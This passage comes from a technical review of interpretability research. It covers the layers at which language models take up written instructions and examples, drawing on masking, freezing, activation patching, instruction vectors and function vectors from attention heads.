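The figures for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and Llama-7B come from the preprint, and the others come from the final version. They are rough readings of a curve. The preprint gives layers 13 to 15 as the general range for Llama-7B, which fits translation into English better than into French. The final version reports that Llama 3.1 levels off at layer 16 when translating into French, but elsewhere describes it as very close to its ceiling at layer 14.

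GPT-Neo's recognition point is at 78 percent of its depth, past what are usually called the middle layers. Sia and colleagues could not explain the differences between models by size or architecture. They found that the number of examples had little effect on where the plateau began, and that translation between English and Portuguese gave nearly identical curves. The earlier plateau for translation into English probably reflects the amount of English in the training data.

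The researchers tested code generation on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, each of which a model passes if its program works. StarCoder2, a family of models trained mainly on code, showed the same steep rise as in translation. Llama 2, which did poorly on these problems, improved only gradually as the mask started at later layers. A clear recognition point may therefore appear only when a model is good at the task.

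StarCoder2 also did well when the researchers hid only the examples and left the instruction visible. The instruction and the problem were enough to prompt a Python program, which the model already tended to write. This is a general weakness of the method, because hiding an instruction makes no difference at any layer if the model would follow it by default.

Instruction tuning did not noticeably move the recognition point. Performance levelled off at about the same layer in Llama-7B and its chat version, and likewise in Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version. The tuned models did better than the base models only when the mask started at an early layer and hid the examples but not the instruction, as one would expect of models that rely more on written instructions.

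These results give only limited evidence about how models follow written instructions. GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored almost 0 when given an instruction without examples, so their recognition points reflect how they infer a task from examples. The Llama models could use the instruction, but the mask that produced their plateau usually also hid five examples.

### Two controls

In the preprint, Sia and colleagues also tested whether the plateau appears because the model stops needing any part of the prompt above a certain layer, including the sentence it has to translate. They hid the entire prompt, leaving only the words the model had already generated. Every model needed the full prompt up to a much higher layer than it needed the instruction and examples, and GPT-Neo and Llama-7B never got back to their unmasked scores.

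The final version adds a test that hides only the source sentence. In Llama 3.1, translation began to recover at a much later layer than when the researchers hid the instruction and examples. It also recovered slowly, often levelling off only a few layers before the end. The model therefore stops needing the task description well before it stops needing the text to translate.

The other control switched off attention in one layer at a time, so that the layer's MLP worked directly on the output of the layer below. In Llama-7B, translation into French worsened most when attention was removed at around layers 15 to 18, where the score had climbed most steeply in the main experiment. In GPT-Neo, it worsened most at around layers 10 to 15, which also matched the steep part of that model's curve but were well below its plateau at layer 25. In the models of about 3 billion parameters, removing attention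 from a single layer in the critical range could stop translation altogether.

Switching off a layer's attention also cuts its access to the source sentence and the preceding words. The damage alone therefore doesn't show that the instruction passes through that layer, although the match with the main experiment makes this more likely. The match is also not exact, because BLOOM tolerated the loss of any one layer's attention only from about layer 26 of 30, well after its recognition point. Some of its attention after that point must therefore do something other than carry information from the instruction.

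Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, by contrast, found that models predict ordinary text fairly well when any one middle layer is removed. If translating when instructed depends more on the middle layers than general fluency does, that would support the claim that damage to them is selective. But the two studies used different models and scores, and Lad and colleagues removed whole layers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

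### Freezing and scrambling earlier tokens

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz altered every token before the current one, whether it belonged to an instruction or not. Besides the swap of "Italy" for "France", they tried three interventions from a chosen layer $k$:

| Intervention | What the current token can still get from earlier tokens above layer $k$ |
|---|---|
| Freezing | Their states as they were at layer $k$ |
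| Noise | Random vectors, or the original states with their entries shuffled |
| Skipping attention | Nothing |

Freezing sets the states of the earlier tokens in all higher layers to their values at layer $k$:

$$X^{\ell}_{1,\dots,n-1}=X^{k}_{1,\dots,n-1}\qquad\text{for all }\ell>k$$

Noise replaces the states only at layer $k$, and the higher layers process the result as usual. The replacement vectors have the same length as the originals, so any effect comes from their content.

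The experiments used Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each. When the models had to name the capitals of 194 countries, freezing the top half of the layers did not reduce accuracy, and neither did noise in roughly the top 30 percent. In almost all cases, accuracy was near chance when the intervention came at or below a critical layer, and rose sharply when it came just above that layer. The critical layer ranged from 8, for freezing in Llama2-7B, to 25, for shuffled states in Yi-6B.

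Results were weaker on harder tasks. On SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph, Llama2-7B tolerated freezing from about layer 20 and noise from layers 25 to 27. Yi-6B tolerated freezing from layer 25 but never fully recovered from noise. Mistral-7B tolerated freezing only after layer 30. On news summarisation, noise substantially lowered the scores of both Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

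Llemma-7B, which could not do sums without attention in its upper layers, performed well when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the earlier tokens from layer 16 onward. When they replaced those tokens with noise instead, the model matched its normal accuracy only if the noise started in the top 10 percent of layers. It therefore still had to attend to the numbers in late layers, even though the numbers needed no further processing.

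### How the two results fit together

Freezing is a mild intervention because the upper layers can still attend to the instruction in its frozen form. If freezing from a given layer onward does no harm, the earlier tokens have already computed what later tokens will need from them, but later tokens may still be using it. Noise destroys the content, so it is closer to hiding the whole prompt. Both become harmless only in late layers, if at all. In their main experiment, Sia and colleagues hide only the instruction and examples, which becomes harmless around the middle layers in the Llama models.

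The results suggest that by about the middle of the stack, a simple task has spread from the instruction and examples to the tokens that follow. Pola and Balasubramanian similarly conclude from their swaps that later layers do not reread the instruction's key words. Attention to the content of the question or passage seems to continue for several more layers. In the last layers, attention to the prompt seems to add little when the answer is a capital city, but it can still matter for a sum or a summary.

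If an instruction really is dispensable above the recognition point, software could stop processing it there. Sia and colleagues estimate the share of computation saved as

$$\frac{n-r}{n}\times\frac{k}{k+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of layers, $r$ is the recognition point and $k$ is the number of examples, each about as long as the test sentence. For Llama 3.1 with $r=14$ and five examples, this gives 47 percent.

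### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer mask on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran the nearest equivalent to the freezing experiment in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for all tokens up to a chosen position and measured how much the computation at later positions changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They extended their main results to other models, including Qwen.

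They also replaced one token's state in Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average, layer by layer, to see how long the model used that token. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered equally up to the middle of the stack and had minimal effect after it. The result was less clear for an example that required two steps of reasoning. *Probe and Skip* (2026), a paper on faster processing of long texts, similarly found that stopping updates to almost all context tokens in deep attention layers had little effect.

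These findings extend the two-phase pattern to a much larger model, but Csordás and colleagues based most of their measurements on ten school-level maths problems and did not separate instructions from the rest of the prompt.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, removed attention in every layer from a chosen one to the top of Llama-3-8B, an older model. The prompts asked for the sum of two numbers, with answers from 200 to 999, each a single token. Accuracy was about 0 percent without attention in layers 17 to 32, but at least 99.9 percent without it in layers 18 to 32. Layer 17 was therefore the last layer where the model needed attention for this task.

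Yan's result complicates the earlier one for Llemma-7B. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggested that arithmetic might require attention through the last layer because every token of a sum is critical. Yan's sums were longer, and Llama-3-8B did them without attention in almost half its layers. The difference may lie in the model or the prompt format, so a failure on one model is weak evidence about what a task requires.

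Research on Google's Gemma-2 suggests that some models gather the task in later layers. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how the 2-billion-parameter version infers a task, such as naming a country's capital, from examples. In the lower half of the layers, each example took in information from the ones before it. The last token of the prompt then collected the task from the examples, mostly in the middle and upper layers. This fits the late plateau in GPT-Neo better than the plateau in Llama, though the prompts contained no written instruction.

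### Rules that need checking throughout an answer

Translation is a favourable case for early reading because the instruction is short and applies to every word in the same way, and the model needs little more from it than the target language. If the system prompt for the cooking assistant instead required a warning whenever a dish contains nuts, the model would have to connect "pesto" with pine nuts before the rule became relevant. If it made that connection only in the upper layers, it might need to attend to the rule there too.

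The experiments that hid the source sentence give some reason to expect this. A translator needs a different part of the sentence for each new word, and Llama 3.1 needed access to the sentence until a much later layer than it needed the instruction. If the model must compare a rule with each sentence it writes, it might also need access to that rule until a later layer than it needs an instruction like "Translate from English to French".

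*Semantic Gravity Wells* offers a partial test, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told not to use a certain word. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0. The study replaced the residual stream at the position where the answer begins with the one from a run without the prohibition. Up to layer 17, this changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01. The prohibition's effect must therefore have reached that position through attention to other tokens in layers 18 to 27. At layer 27, where no later layer could restore the effect, the same replacement raised the probability by 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed.

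So the model was still retrieving something about the prohibition after 64 percent of its depth. It may have attended to the prohibition itself or to the question's tokens, which came later and could already have contained information about the rule. In the second case, hiding the prohibition from layer 18 onward would not reduce compliance. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it did not block attention. It also examined only one-word answers.

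*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) gave a model an optimised instruction of about 1,850 tokens on how to assign labels. Hiding the instruction lowered accuracy, which shows that the model used it. At layers 12, 19 and 25, most of the attention within the instruction went to the opening task statement and the closing format rule, and little went to the detailed criteria between them. The model may have taken in the criteria at other layers or made little use of them. Hiding only the criteria, layer by layer, would help to show which explanation is right.

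The type of instruction probably also matters. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared system prompts in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Prompts that set a persona or a format changed the models' intermediate states deeply, while safety prompts barely did, even though a simple classifier could detect the prompts at every layer. The study measured changes in internal states, not whether the models still needed to attend to the prompt, but its results make it less likely that models recognize all system prompts at a single layer.

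A model may also have to retrieve the task repeatedly as it writes a long answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models that had to infer tasks from examples. They took the internal state at the token just before an answer and copied it into a prompt without examples. This often made the model perform the task, but the effect tended to fade over longer outputs. When an answer had several distinct parts, such as an antonym followed by a capital city, the copied state usually supported only the first part. The information for later parts formed at the commas before them.

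This is compatible with an early recognition point. The layer-by-layer mask lets the lower layers attend to the instruction at every new token, so a model could return to the instruction at each comma without needing it in the upper layers. It does mean, though, that a recognition point at layer 16 does not justify deleting the instruction once the answer has begun.

Longer answers also make the masking experiment harder to interpret. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* compared the internal states of small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models after two different prompts followed by the same text. Beyond the first layers, the difference between the states shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt and $\alpha$ is about 0.55 to 0.7. With $\alpha=0.6$, making the text ten times longer reduces the difference to about a quarter. Some of the prompt pairs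 were an English sentence and its French translation, and the paper suggests that a model keeps writing in a language mainly because the text it has already generated is in that language.

Once an answer is well under way in French, hiding "Always answer in French" from any layer onward might therefore do no harm. The rule about nuts would be a better test because nothing in the answer reflects the rule until the first dish with nuts comes up. The model can then give the warning only if it has kept the rule in some form or can still attend to it.

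## Swapping internal states between prompts to find where the instruction is held

Hiding an instruction tests when a model can do without it. To find where the model keeps the information, researchers use activation patching. They run a model on two prompts, copy the internal state at one position and layer from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue from there. If the second run gives the first prompt's answer, the copied state held whatever made the two answers differ. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used this method to swap "Italy" for "France", and Dumas and colleagues used it to separate the language of an answer from its concept.

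### One word that decides the answer

Pola and Balasubramanian wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single instruction word. In one pair, both prompts list two fields, "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and tell the model to return the value of the requested field. One prompt requests "glyph", so the right answer is "sigma", and the other requests "fruit", so the right answer is "orange". The requested words have the same number of tokens, so every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

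They built two more sets of prompts in the same way. In one, the model reads a sentence in which two people each suggest a place, then has to say who wanted to go to the park or who wanted to go to the river. In the other, it has to give the first or last letter of a word such as "moonlight". The prompts contain all the necessary information, so the answers don't depend on facts the model learned in training. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

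Call the prompt that receives the state $B$, the prompt that supplies it $S$, and the set of swapped positions $M$. At layer $\ell$, the residual stream at position $i$ becomes

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}=\begin{cases}h_i^{(\ell)}(S) & \text{if } i\in M\\ h_i^{(\ell)}(B) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the layers above process this mixture as usual. The flip rate is the share of the $N$ prompt pairs for which the patched run gives the answer to $S$:

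$$\mathrm{FlipRate}_{\ell}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat y^{\,\text{patched}}_{n}=y^{S}_{n}\right]$$

When the swap is at the instruction word, both ends of the curve are predictable. Swapping the word's initial vector has the same effect as typing the other word, so the flip rate must start high if the model can do the task. After the top layer, no attention remains to carry the word's state to other positions, so the flip rate must end at zero. The useful information is where the curve falls and how steeply.

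A swap at an intermediate layer gives later positions conflicting information. Suppose the researchers replace the internal state for "glyph" with the one for "fruit" at layer 10. The positions after the word have already received some information about "glyph" through the lower layers, but from then on they can get only "fruit" from that position. If the answer flips, the information they receive above layer 10 outweighs what they received below it.

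### Fitting the onset

Pola and Balasubramanian reduce each curve to a single number, which they call the onset. They fit a step to the flip rates $f_\ell$, with one average before the break and another after it, and choose the break $k$ that leaves the smallest squared error:

$$\min_{k}\;\sum_{\ell\le k}\left(f_\ell-\bar f_{\le k}\right)^2+\sum_{\ell>k}\left(f_\ell-\bar f_{>k}\right)^2$$

Each side of the break must contain at least two layers, and the onset is the last layer before the break. Suppose a model with eight layers has flip rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The error is 0.04 for a break after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 3 and 0.37 after layer 5, so the onset is layer 4. The method would also place an onset in the middle of a curve that slopes evenly from 1 to 0, so the onset means little unless the drop is steep.

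In the three single-step tasks, the flip rate dropped steeply and was nearly zero after the onset. The depth of the onset varied with the task and the model, but the flip rate was consistently lower after it than before.

Pola and Balasubramanian describe the onset as the point "where reading gives way to doing". The experiment provides better evidence that reading ends there than that doing begins there. After the onset, the state at the instruction word no longer affects the answer. But the swaps don't show when the model starts to look up "sigma". It could start below the onset, while later positions are still receiving information from the instruction word, or several layers above it.

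The word they swap is also a limited kind of instruction. In the field and travel prompts, it works like a search term, changing the item to find but not the operation. Only the letter prompts change the operation, from taking the first letter to taking the last.

The researchers then combined the tasks to see whether harder instructions have a later onset. One prompt contains a record with "color: indigo" and "animal: camel", and an instruction to give the first letter of the selected field's value. The correct answer is "i" for "color" and "c" for "animal". The onset was at about the same layer as in the single-step tasks, but the flip rate tapered off in later layers, which makes the fitted layer less precise.

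They conclude that a more complex procedure doesn't move the instruction deeper into the model. However, the swapped word always belongs to the first step. In this example it selects the field, while the request for a first letter is the same in both prompts. The result shows that the model takes up the first step's selector at a similar depth whether or not another step follows, but it doesn't show at what depth the model takes up the instruction for the second step.

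### Controls and the end of the prompt

As a control, Pola and Balasubramanian swapped the states of tokens from the part of the prompt that contains the facts, such as the record. They wanted to check that flips come from the instruction rather than from the position or size of the swapped states. The control swaps flipped no answers at any layer, but they could not have changed any answer, because the swapped states were the same in both runs. The facts are identical in both prompts and come before the instruction word, and causal masking keeps that word from affecting earlier positions. The control therefore mainly confirms that the code worked. A stronger one would put an unrelated state at the position of the instruction word.

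In Llama 3.1 8B, swaps at the last token of the prompt started to flip answers only after the onset. If there are layers where neither a swap at the instruction word nor one at the last token flips the answer, the instruction word no longer decides the answer there and the last token doesn't yet. The tokens in between, such as those of the request for a one-word answer, may hold the information at those layers, or it may be spread over several positions, so that no single swap is enough. Patching the tokens in between would help to tell which.

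Swapping the state at the last token never flipped as many answers as swapping it at the instruction word. Pola and Balasubramanian suggest that the last token holds a weaker, more compressed form of the instruction, but this is hard to reconcile with how a transformer works. The model predicts the next token only from the final state at the last position, so replacing that state must produce exactly the answer to the other prompt. The flip rate at the last token should therefore be as high in the top layer as the flip rate at the instruction word is in the first. Information held at other positions could delay the rise to later layers, but could not lower the rate at the top layer. Perhaps the chat template placed more tokens after the one they swapped, or perhaps they did not patch the output of the top layer. Either way, the lower peak is not a good measure of how much of the instruction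 the last token holds.

### Moving an instruction into a prompt without one

*Patches of Nonlinearity* tests a different position, the last token of the instruction. The instruction "Given an adjective, state its antonym." ends in a full stop, and an adjective follows. The paper examines whether the model summarises the instruction at that full stop before it processes the adjective, and calls this summary an instruction vector.

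The researchers tested OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of tasks with the same input but different instructions. For an adjective, the model had to give either the antonym or the comparative. For an animal, it had to give the typical colour or say whether the animal can fly. The researchers also used four tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. These included counting the objects in a sentence and choosing which of two statements is sarcastic.

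The researchers removed the instruction rather than swapping it for another, so the model received only a filler token and the adjective. They then replaced the filler token's state in one or more layers with the state of the full stop from the complete prompt. If the right answer rose in the model's ranking, the full stop's state must have carried useful information.

The table shows the largest average gains from patching one or two layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, whose 16 layers are numbered from 0 to 15. Each gain is a rise in the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if the answer comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on. SFT and DPO are two later stages of the model's training. Where several choices of layers tied, the table gives a single layer if one was among them, and otherwise the first pair listed.

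| Task | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 (layers 1 and 14) | 0.14 (layer 3) | 0.13 (layers 3 and 14) |
| Comparative | 0.08 (layer 1) | 0.08 (layer 0) | 0.07 (layer 0) |
| Colour | 0.15 (layers 6 and 13) | 0.11 (layers 3 and 13) | 0.12 (layers 0 and 13) |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 (layers 4 and 8) | 0.05 (layers 3 and 7) | 0.04 (layers 3 and 7) |

The state of one full stop therefore restores only a small part of the task. A gain of about 0.05 would result if the right answer moved from 50th place to 14th in every prompt, or from far down the list to first place in one prompt out of 20. On the four BIG-bench tasks, the best gain in the 1-billion model after SFT rounded to 0.00. The 7-billion model after SFT gained 0.14 on sarcasm, 0.04 on metaphors, and 0.01 or less on the other two.

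Some of these gains may have little to do with the instruction. Layer 0 alone produced a gain of 0.13 on antonyms after SFT, almost as much as layer 3, even though the full stop has had at most one round of attention by then. Part of the gain could come from replacing an odd filler token with an ordinary full stop. Moving the full stop's state from the comparative instruction into a prompt scored for antonyms would separate the two effects. That state would still replace the filler token but would carry the wrong task, so it should not help if the gain comes from the instruction.

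### When layers work together

The main claim of *Patches of Nonlinearity* is that instruction vectors are superadditive, meaning that patching two layers at once helps more than the two separate effects would suggest. If $f$ is the gain from patching, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the states in two layers, the claim is

$$f(x_i\cup x_j)\ge f(x_i)+f(x_j)$$

The paper's example uses layers 3 and 7 of the 1-billion-parameter model and the question of whether an animal can fly. After SFT, patching both layers gave a gain of 0.05. Neither layer alone was among the ten best choices, the lowest of which gained 0.02. Their separate gains therefore add up to no more than about 0.04, and the advantage of patching both is small. The advantage is clearer in the base model, where patching layers 4 and 8 together gained 0.17, while neither could have gained more than about 0.05 alone.

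This may be because, after a patch in layer 3, the higher layers process the filler's position without the words of the instruction before it, so its state drifts from what it would have been in the complete prompt. Also patching layer 7 would correct the drift, so later tokens could attend to a useful state at both depths.

But the pattern doesn't always hold. In the DPO version, layer 0 alone gained 0.10 on antonyms and layer 3 alone gained 0.11, yet together they gained only 0.07. The inequality also holds whenever the second layer adds nothing, so satisfying it doesn't show that the two layers interact. On antonyms after SFT, for example, layers 3 and 15 together gained 0.14, the same as layer 3 alone.

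The paper reports overwhelming statistical support for the inequality, with p-values below $10^{-198}$, but these appear to come from an error in units. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers recorded a 1 if the inequality held and a 0 if it did not. They then ran a t-test, which takes the average, subtracts a reference value and divides by the standard error. For layers 3 and 7 after SFT, they report a result of −1,012. Together with its p-value, this matches an average of 0.39 and a reference value of 50:

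$$\frac{0.39-50}{0.04902}\approx-1012$$

The reference value was presumably meant to be 50 percent, or 0.5. Other results in the paper's tables fit the same calculation. An average between 0 and 1 will always be far from 50, so the p-values are not evidence of superadditivity. By this calculation, the inequality held for layers 3 and 7 in only 39 of the 100 prompts, and a minority of prompts with large joint effects probably produced the higher average.

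The data show that the effects of patching different layers don't simply add up. Patching some pairs of layers together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, while patching other pairs has a smaller one. A study that patches one layer at a time may therefore miss layers that help only in combination with others.

### How instruction vectors are read

The same researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from internal states. They wrote 200 versions of each instruction with the help of a language model, recorded the state at the last token (the full stop), and trained the probe to identify the task from that state. It was right more than 98 percent of the time, in the base model as well as the trained ones, so the state at the full stop reliably contains information about the preceding instruction. But the versions of an instruction share much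 of their vocabulary, so the probe may partly detect words rather than the task. Its success also doesn't show that the model uses this information.

To find out how the model uses the vector, the researchers wanted a method that didn't depend on adding up the effects of separate patches. They traced the information without changing anything. For a single input, each unit inside an MLP is either on or off, at least if the MLP uses the original $\max(0,x)$ nonlinearity. If one records this pattern in a diagonal matrix $D$ of ones and zeros, the MLP becomes a fixed linear map for that input:

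$$V = W_2\,D\,W_1$$

They treated normalisation in a similar way. The whole model then becomes a sum of routes from each prompt token to the answer, and one can calculate how much each route contributes to predicting the right word. This description holds only for that input and others very close to it.

In each layer, information can stay at its position or move through one of $H$ attention heads, and can then go through the MLP or around it, which makes $2(H+1)$ options. A model with 16 heads and 16 layers would have about $10^{24}$ possible routes, even before counting the tokens each head could attend to. The researchers therefore followed each head only to the token that got most of its attention, and kept only the routes that placed the right answer among the model's 100 most likely words. They ran this analysis only on the 1-billion-parameter models because of memory limits.

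In most cases, more of these routes started from the full stop at the end of the instruction than from any other token the researchers examined, even though earlier tokens have more possible routes to the answer. The exception was the instruction about flying, which states the task in one sentence and asks for a yes or no in a second. The full stop after its first sentence had the most routes, so the model seems to have summarised the task as soon as it was stated. For antonyms, when the researchers followed each head to more than one token, the token just before the full stop had more routes than the full stop itself.

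They then compared which heads were active on the routes from the full stop under different instructions. Nearly the same heads were active in the lowest layers whatever the instruction, while those active in later layers differed from task to task. The researchers conclude that the early layers build every instruction vector by the same mechanism, and that the finished vector selects the pathway through the later layers.

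The tracing only weakly supports the second half of this account. When the researchers followed each head to its two most attended tokens instead of one, the set of active heads changed even though the instruction stayed the same. For the adjective tasks, the overlap between the two settings (the share of heads active in both out of those active in either) was 0.81 to 0.91 in layers 0 and 1, but only 0.18 to 0.27 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.24 to 0.48 in layers 14 and 15. The choice of tracing rule therefore strongly affects the later layers, which makes it harder to attribute differences there to the instruction. The rule also relies on attention weights, which can be large even where a head copies nothing useful. And since the tracing changes nothing in the model, it can't show that a different instruction vector would redirect the computation.

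OLMo-2 is useful for studying where this ability comes from because its developers released the model at several stages of training. The base model has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers to instructions, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the resulting model on pairs of answers, one preferred over the other. *Patches of Nonlinearity* concludes that the base model already forms instruction vectors, and that training on instructions teaches the model to use those vectors to select a pathway.

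The evidence for the first part is good, since the probe and the patches both work on the base model. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the patches even helped the base model most on the task of judging whether an animal can fly. But training changed which layers were most effective, for example from 4 and 8 to 3 and 7 on that task, and spread the effects over more combinations of layers.

The evidence that training adds the ability to use the vectors is less clear. On the question about flying, the patches raised the raw score of the right answer by 0.66 in the 7-billion-parameter base model and by 5.36 after DPO. But the best gains in reciprocal rank were similar, at 0.06 in the base model and 0.04 after DPO. The researchers prefer ranks because a patch can raise the raw scores of all words at once.

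### How compactly each layer represents the task

*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how clearly the states in each layer distinguish one task from another, using prompts that convey the task only through examples. The model should continue "a → b, b → c, c →" with "d", but "a → A, b → B, c →" with "C". Both prompts end in "c →", so the model has to infer the task from the earlier examples.

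They used ten tasks of this kind, five with letters and five with lists, with 100 prompts per task and usually 15 examples in each. At every layer, they recorded the state at the last token. If a layer represents the task compactly, prompts for the same task should have similar states, and prompts for different tasks should have states that lie far apart. The measure compares the two:

$$\mathrm{TDNV}^{(\ell)}=\sum_{t}\sum_{t'\ne t}\frac{\mathrm{var}_t^{(\ell)}+\mathrm{var}_{t'}^{(\ell)}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t^{(\ell)}-\bar h_{t'}^{(\ell)}\rVert^2}$$

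Here $\mathrm{var}_t$ is the average squared distance of a task's states from their mean $\bar h_t$. If two tasks each have a variance of 3 and the squared distance between their means is 12, they contribute 6/24, or 0.25, each time the pair appears in the sum. A lower total means a more compact and distinct representation.

In models including Llama 3, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, the value fell through the early layers, reached a minimum at an intermediate layer and then rose. Jiang and colleagues call these phases compression and expansion, and two further tests support their interpretation. Inserting the state from one layer into a prompt without examples worked best at about the layer where the representation was most compact. When they applied the model's final prediction step to the intermediate states, the right answer began to appear only after that layer.

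The pattern depends on training and on a clear task. A model with random weights gave a flat curve, and the dip appeared and deepened during training. The variance of the representation within a task shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With up to 40 percent of the examples wrong, the tasks remained distinct and the model performed almost as well as before, but the pattern disappeared when all the examples were wrong.

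Jiang and colleagues also found compression and expansion in Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. A compact representation of the task around the middle layers is therefore not evidence that attention produced it, even though a transformer must use attention to bring information from the examples to the last token. The result supports a special role for intermediate layers in representing a task, but other kinds of experiment are needed to determine the role of attention.

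### Why the depths differ

The most effective layers for instruction vectors tend to be early. In the 1-billion OLMo-2 model, layer 3 of 16 appears in many of the best combinations after training. In the 7-billion model, the best pairs for the comparative task combined layers 5 to 9 of 32. However, Sia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B still needed its translation instruction and examples until about layers 13 to 16 of 32, the task-recognition point. The models and tasks differ, but such a gap is likely even within a single model because the experiments detect different events.

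In the pasta example, the model can gather the meaning of "Always answer in French" at the full stop within a few layers, because the words are close together and later tokens can't affect them. But the answer can't be in French until that information reaches the marker that opens the answer. The full stop might hold the whole instruction by layer 8, for example, and the marker might not receive it until layer 15.

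The effect of patching at the full stop depends on both the formation of the summary and its handover to later tokens. A patch does little in the lowest layers if the summary has not yet formed, and little in the highest layers even if the summary is perfect, because few layers remain in which later tokens could attend to it. Patching therefore works best in the layers between, which biases the result towards earlier layers than those where the instruction takes effect. Pola and Balasubramanian's swaps detect only the handover. The word "glyph" identifies the field from the first layer, so the swaps cannot show a summary forming, and the onset shows when later positions have taken the information they need. Jiang and colleagues measure the last token of the prompt, where the task can become compact only after the information has arrived.

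The terms can also make the instruction vector seem more like a decision than it is. *Patches of Nonlinearity* describes models as processing instructions eagerly because they form the summary before the question, but causal masking prevents the state at the full stop from ever depending on the question. The experiment does show that this state is useful for answering the question. Much of the computation that applies the instruction may still happen at later positions, as Li, Campbell and colleagues found when information about the later parts of an answer formed only as the model reached them.

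Almost all of this evidence comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and from tasks with one-word answers. Pola and Balasubramanian excluded step-by-step reasoning and questions that require outside knowledge, and the OLMo-2 experiments kept the instruction separate from the input. None of these studies tested a standing instruction, which would have to affect every token of a long answer.

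Longer instructions may also lack a single position to patch. Even in the two-sentence request about flying animals, the first full stop mattered more than the last. A system prompt with a role, a language and a list of rules could have a summary at the end of each sentence, and later tokens could draw on several of these summaries. Swapping the state at any one of those positions might then change nothing, even though the model depends on all of them together.

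## The individual attention heads that carry instructions

Patching a whole position can show that the position holds an instruction, but not which attention heads brought the instruction there. Each head adds its own output to the residual stream, so researchers can replace, remove or amplify one head's output and leave the others alone. A small share of the heads seems to produce much of the effect that simple instructions have on the model's output, but different kinds of instruction depend on different heads.

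### Scoring heads and building a function vector

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared giving a model a task through a written instruction, such as "Map country names to their capitals", with giving it through a series of worked examples, such as Japan and Tokyo, then Chile and Santiago. They used 50 simple tasks with short answers, including antonyms, capitals and single-word translations.

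To score a head, they run the model on prompts that state the task and that it answers correctly, and average the head's output at the last token. They then run the model on a prompt that doesn't state the task, replace the head's output with this average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The rise is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(h)=P\big(y\mid \tilde p,\;a_h:=\bar a_h^{\,t}\big)-P\big(y\mid \tilde p\big)$$

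Here $\tilde p$ is the prompt without the task, $y$ is the first token of the correct answer, $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is its average for task $t$. If the probability of "Cairo" rises from 2 to 3 percent, the head's score is 0.01.

The prompt without the task must otherwise resemble the original, or the score would partly reflect the effect of removing any text. For worked examples, Davidson and colleagues shuffle the answers, so that "Santiago" might follow "Japan". For instructions, they substitute random tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task, each of about the same length and probability as the original instruction.

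They then take the 20 heads with the highest average effect across tasks, the set $A$, and add up their average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector:

$$v_t=\sum_{h\in A}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

The heads are the same for every task, and only their outputs differ. In 2024, Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors for worked examples, and Davidson and colleagues later extended them to written instructions. An instruction vector, by contrast, is the whole internal state at the end of the instruction.

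To test a function vector, the researchers gave the model only an input, such as "Egypt", and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model (after layer 9 of 28 or layer 11 of 32). Without the vector, accuracy was below 20 percent, since the correct answer to "Egypt" could be a capital, a currency or a translation. With it, accuracy rose above 50 percent in the best models. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached 85 percent with written instructions, so the outputs of 20 heads reproduce much, but not all, of an instruction's effect.

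Adding the vector worked best at layer 11 of 28 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and layer 14 of 32 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. In all the models, the best layer was between a quarter and half of the way up. This is where the remaining layers can best use the vector, but the heads may be in other layers, because the vector combines outputs from several layers and is added at only one.

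### Instruction heads and example heads

The heads that matter most for instructions are mostly different from those that matter most for examples. The top 20 heads for each share 4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B, both before and after instruction tuning. That is still about ten times the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 20 would share an average of 0.4 heads in the 8B model, which has 1,024 heads, and 0.6 in the 3B model, which has 672.

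The cut-off at 20 heads may also make the two sets look more separate than they are, because single heads have small effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the top instruction heads each raise the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and the top example heads by 1.5. A head ranked 25th, which the cut-off excludes, could be nearly as useful as one ranked 15th. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a model spreads task inference over more heads when given an instruction than when given examples.

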